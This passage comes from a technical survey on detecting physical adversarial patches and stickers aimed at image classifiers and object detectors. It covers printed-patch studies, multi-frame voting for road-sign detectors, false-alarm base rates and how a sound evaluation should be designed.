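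REAP has no results for OOD detectors, but the lighting effect probably applies to them too. REAP's rendering is also differentiable, so a researcher can compute how each patch pixel affects the classifier and the detector, and use this to design an adaptive attack under fairly realistic conditions.

### Photographs of printed patches

For APRICOT, Braunegg and colleagues designed 60 patches to make object detectors detect objects that aren't there, such as an apple or a person. They printed each patch 10 inches wide on matte card. Twenty volunteers photographed the patches with phones, indoors and outdoors, from different distances and angles. A patch generally fills about 2% of the photograph.

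The patches worked less well in photographs than in digital tests. Patches designed for Faster R-CNN made it detect the intended object in 50% of digital images but only 17% of photographs. They caused a false detection of any class in 89% of digital images and 43% of photographs.

Printing may not be the main reason the intended object was detected less often in photographs, because the digital patches were also much larger, at 5% to 25% of the image. Among patches that covered less than 10%, the intended object was detected in 7% of digital images and 15% of photographs. False detections of any class were still less common in photographs, at 41% compared with 80%. A fair comparison therefore has to use patches of similar size.

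The team also trained a network to find patches. They had no large set of photographs for training, so they digitally pasted newly generated patches onto everyday scenes. As a control, they trained another network on squares and other shapes filled with random noise. Average precision on the APRICOT photographs, counting a patch as found if the predicted box overlapped it sufficiently, was:

| Training patches | Network finds patches and ordinary objects | Network finds only patches |
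|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 94.3% | 73.9% |
| Random noise | 93.6% | 47.8% |

The network found almost all the printed patches, which is encouraging for detectors trained on digital data. But when the network also learned to recognise ordinary objects, training on random noise worked nearly as well as training on real attacks. The network may mainly have learned to detect bright, highly textured shapes that are not familiar objects. Its most confident false alarms were mostly colourful, textured objects, so a poster or a child's drawing might also trigger it.

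Braunegg and colleagues tested three kinds of score that need no examples of attacks:

- **Density.** For each class, they estimated how common an object's features are among the network's detections in ordinary pictures.
- **Uncertainty.** They repeatedly switched off a random half of the features and measured how much the predicted class changed.
- **Reconstruction error.** An autoencoder trained on ordinary pictures rebuilt small squares of each photograph, and the score was the difference from the original.

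They applied the first two scores to 4,428 detections from a network, 273 of which were caused by patches. Both scores separated these from the other detections, uncertainty especially well. The researchers think this is because many patches produce a class other than the intended one, which leaves the network close to a boundary between classes. If so, the uncertainty score might do worse against a patch that reliably produces its target class. Combining the two scores required some examples of attacks and worked only slightly better than uncertainty alone.

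Reconstruction error also distinguished patches from their surroundings, but it gave false alarms on foliage and other fine natural textures. A density score computed from the same autoencoder performed poorly. The paper shows these results only as curves, without AUROC figures, so they are hard to compare with results for other detectors.

Zheng and colleagues re-evaluated patch defences in both digital and physical tests. For the physical test, they printed 30 patches designed to hide people from object detectors and took 540 frames with a phone, varying distance, angle and light. The attacks weakened as the camera moved away. The defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of head-on and did better in brighter light.

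Most defences that did well in the digital tests also did well in the physical test. The exception was PAD, which uses a large segmentation network to find and remove patches. In the digital tests, it raised average precision at detecting people from 30.7% to 76.1%, within half a point of the best defence. In the physical test, many other defences did better because PAD often misidentified people as patches and removed them.

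PAD had also resisted adaptive attacks well in digital tests, while attackers easily bypassed SAC. The researchers suggest that PAD's complexity makes it hard to compute how to change a patch to evade it. That could mean PAD is robust, or only that the attack was too weak. Either way, resisting adaptive digital attacks did not guarantee good results with a camera.

### Using several frames of a video

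A car photographs the same sign many times as it approaches, so a detector can combine its decisions across frames. Kaur and colleagues tested a majority vote, in which the system treats a sign as attacked if the detector flags at least half of the recent frames.

One benchmark uses videos of real stop, yield and speed-limit signs with stickers on them, following the method of Eykholt and colleagues. Each video lasts about 12 seconds and begins about 15 metres from the sign. The benchmark compares three detectors, both on single frames and with voting. The first, VisionGuard, brightens the image and measures how much the classifier's probabilities change. The second is the multi-layer Mahalanobis score of Lee and colleagues. The third removes noise from the image, by an amount that depends on the image's entropy, and raises an alarm if the label changes.

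The table shows the share of frames with attacked signs that each detector labelled correctly, first using each frame alone and then using a vote over all frames so far. The classifier was trained on US road signs.

| Detector | Stop | Speed limit | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionGuard | 97.3%, 99.8% | 95.8%, 97.8% | 86.3%, 83.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 83.7%, 98.3% | 82.2%, 99.2% | 34.0%, 33.3% |
| Noise removal | 92.7%, 100% | 34.0%, 11.2% | 68.5%, 77.2% |

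Voting helps most when a detector is usually right. If a detector is right on 80% of frames and its errors are independent, a majority vote over three frames is right 90% of the time. If it is right on only 34%, the vote lowers this to 27%. Voting made the noise-removal detector worse on speed-limit signs in this way.

Kaur and colleagues prove that, for independent frames and a single-frame accuracy $p$ above 50%, voting improves the result whenever the number of frames $L$ satisfies

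$$L > \frac{2\,[\ln 2 - \ln(1-p)]}{(2p-1)^2}$$

This gives more than 80 frames for $p = 60\%$ and more than 9 for $p = 90\%$, twice the numbers in the paper's examples. The condition is very conservative, since even three frames improve any detector that is right more than half the time if the errors are independent.

Real frames from the same video are not independent. They show the same sticker in similar light, so a detector that misses it in one frame is likely to miss it in others. The Mahalanobis detector caught about a third of the attacked yield-sign frames regardless of how many frames it used, which is consistent with it failing on entire videos.

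Voting also reduced false alarms for VisionGuard, from 12.6% to 7.0% on clean stop signs and from 7.4% to zero on clean yield signs. But the Mahalanobis detector still wrongly flagged 40% of clean yield frames after voting over all frames.

The researchers chose the thresholds for VisionGuard and the Mahalanobis detector on photographs of signs with the same kind of stickers as in the videos, so the videos do not test the detectors on unfamiliar attacks. They also counted every frame of a stickered sign as an attack, although the classifier still labelled 22% of the stickered yield-sign frames correctly.

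In a separate test with a patch pasted onto ImageNet photographs, AUROC was 93.5% for VisionGuard and 84.5% for the Mahalanobis detector. On the photographs of stickered signs used to set the thresholds, the detectors scored 89.4% and 81.2%. VisionGuard did better in both tests, but the two tests' classifiers and pictures differ too much to measure the effect of printing.

### One attack among 10,000 signs

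AUROC does not depend on how common attacks are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Suppose one sign in 10,000 carries an attack, and a detector catches 80% of attacks and flags 5% of clean signs. Among 10,000 signs, it raises on average

$$9{,}999 \times 0.05 \approx 500 \text{ false alarms} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 \times 0.8 = 0.8 \text{ true ones}$$

Only about one in 626 of the detector's alarms is real, but 94% would be real in a test with equal numbers of clean and attacked signs.

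A stricter threshold helps, as the next table shows. The table holds the detection rate at 80%, although in practice a stricter threshold would miss more attacks.

| Clean signs flagged | False alarms per 10,000 signs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 0.16% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 44% |

At the 5% false alarm rate, a car that passes 200 signs an hour would have ten false alarms an hour but would meet only one attacked sign every 50 hours. If each alarm made the car brake, the detector could cause more danger than it prevented. If the alarm only added the sign to a list for inspection, the operator could tolerate a higher false alarm rate.

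The false-alarm rate per sign also depends on how the system combines frames. At 30 frames per second, a sign visible for three seconds appears in 90 frames. If the detector has an independent 5% chance of flagging each clean frame, and one flagged frame is enough to raise an alarm, 99% of clean signs will cause a false alarm. Majority voting largely prevents this when errors are scattered across frames, but not when the detector consistently flags a particular clean sign.

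An operator with many cars could wait until three of them flag the same sign. If their errors were independent, only about one unattacked sign in 8,000 would cause three false alarms in a row. But graffiti or an unusual reflection on an unattacked sign might cause a false alarm in every car, so the real rate would be higher.

### What a sound test would report

A test should report successful and failed attacks separately, and compare both with harmless stickers of similar size and colour. The following invented results show why:

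| Photographs | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attack fools the classifier | 400 | 100 (25%) |
| Attack fails | 600 | 540 (90%) |
| Harmless sticker | 1,000 | 600 (60%) |
| No sticker | 1,000 | 50 (5%) |

The detector catches 64% of all attacks but only 25% of those that fool the classifier. It raises no alarm for the remaining 300 photographs that the classifier mislabels. The detector also flags harmless stickers more often than successful attacks, so it seems to respond to stickers in general.

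The final test should include attack designs and methods that were not used to train the detector or choose its threshold. Zhang and colleagues already apply this rule to abnormal classes. The report should give results for each design and each network, because a good average can hide a patch that nearly always evades detection or a network that the detector fails to protect.

The test also needs an attacker who knows the detector. Researchers could optimise patches against both the classifier and the detector using a rendering method like that of Hingun and colleagues, then print the strongest and film them from a moving car. They should publish the attack's settings and its success rate against the classifier alone, so that readers can judge whether the attack was strong enough.

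Measuring false alarms requires a separate recording of ordinary driving in different weather and at different times of day, with false alarms counted per hour and per sign. A few hundred clean signs are too few, because a detector that raises no false alarms on 300 independent signs could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean signs with no false alarms, or 150 hours of driving at 200 signs an hour.
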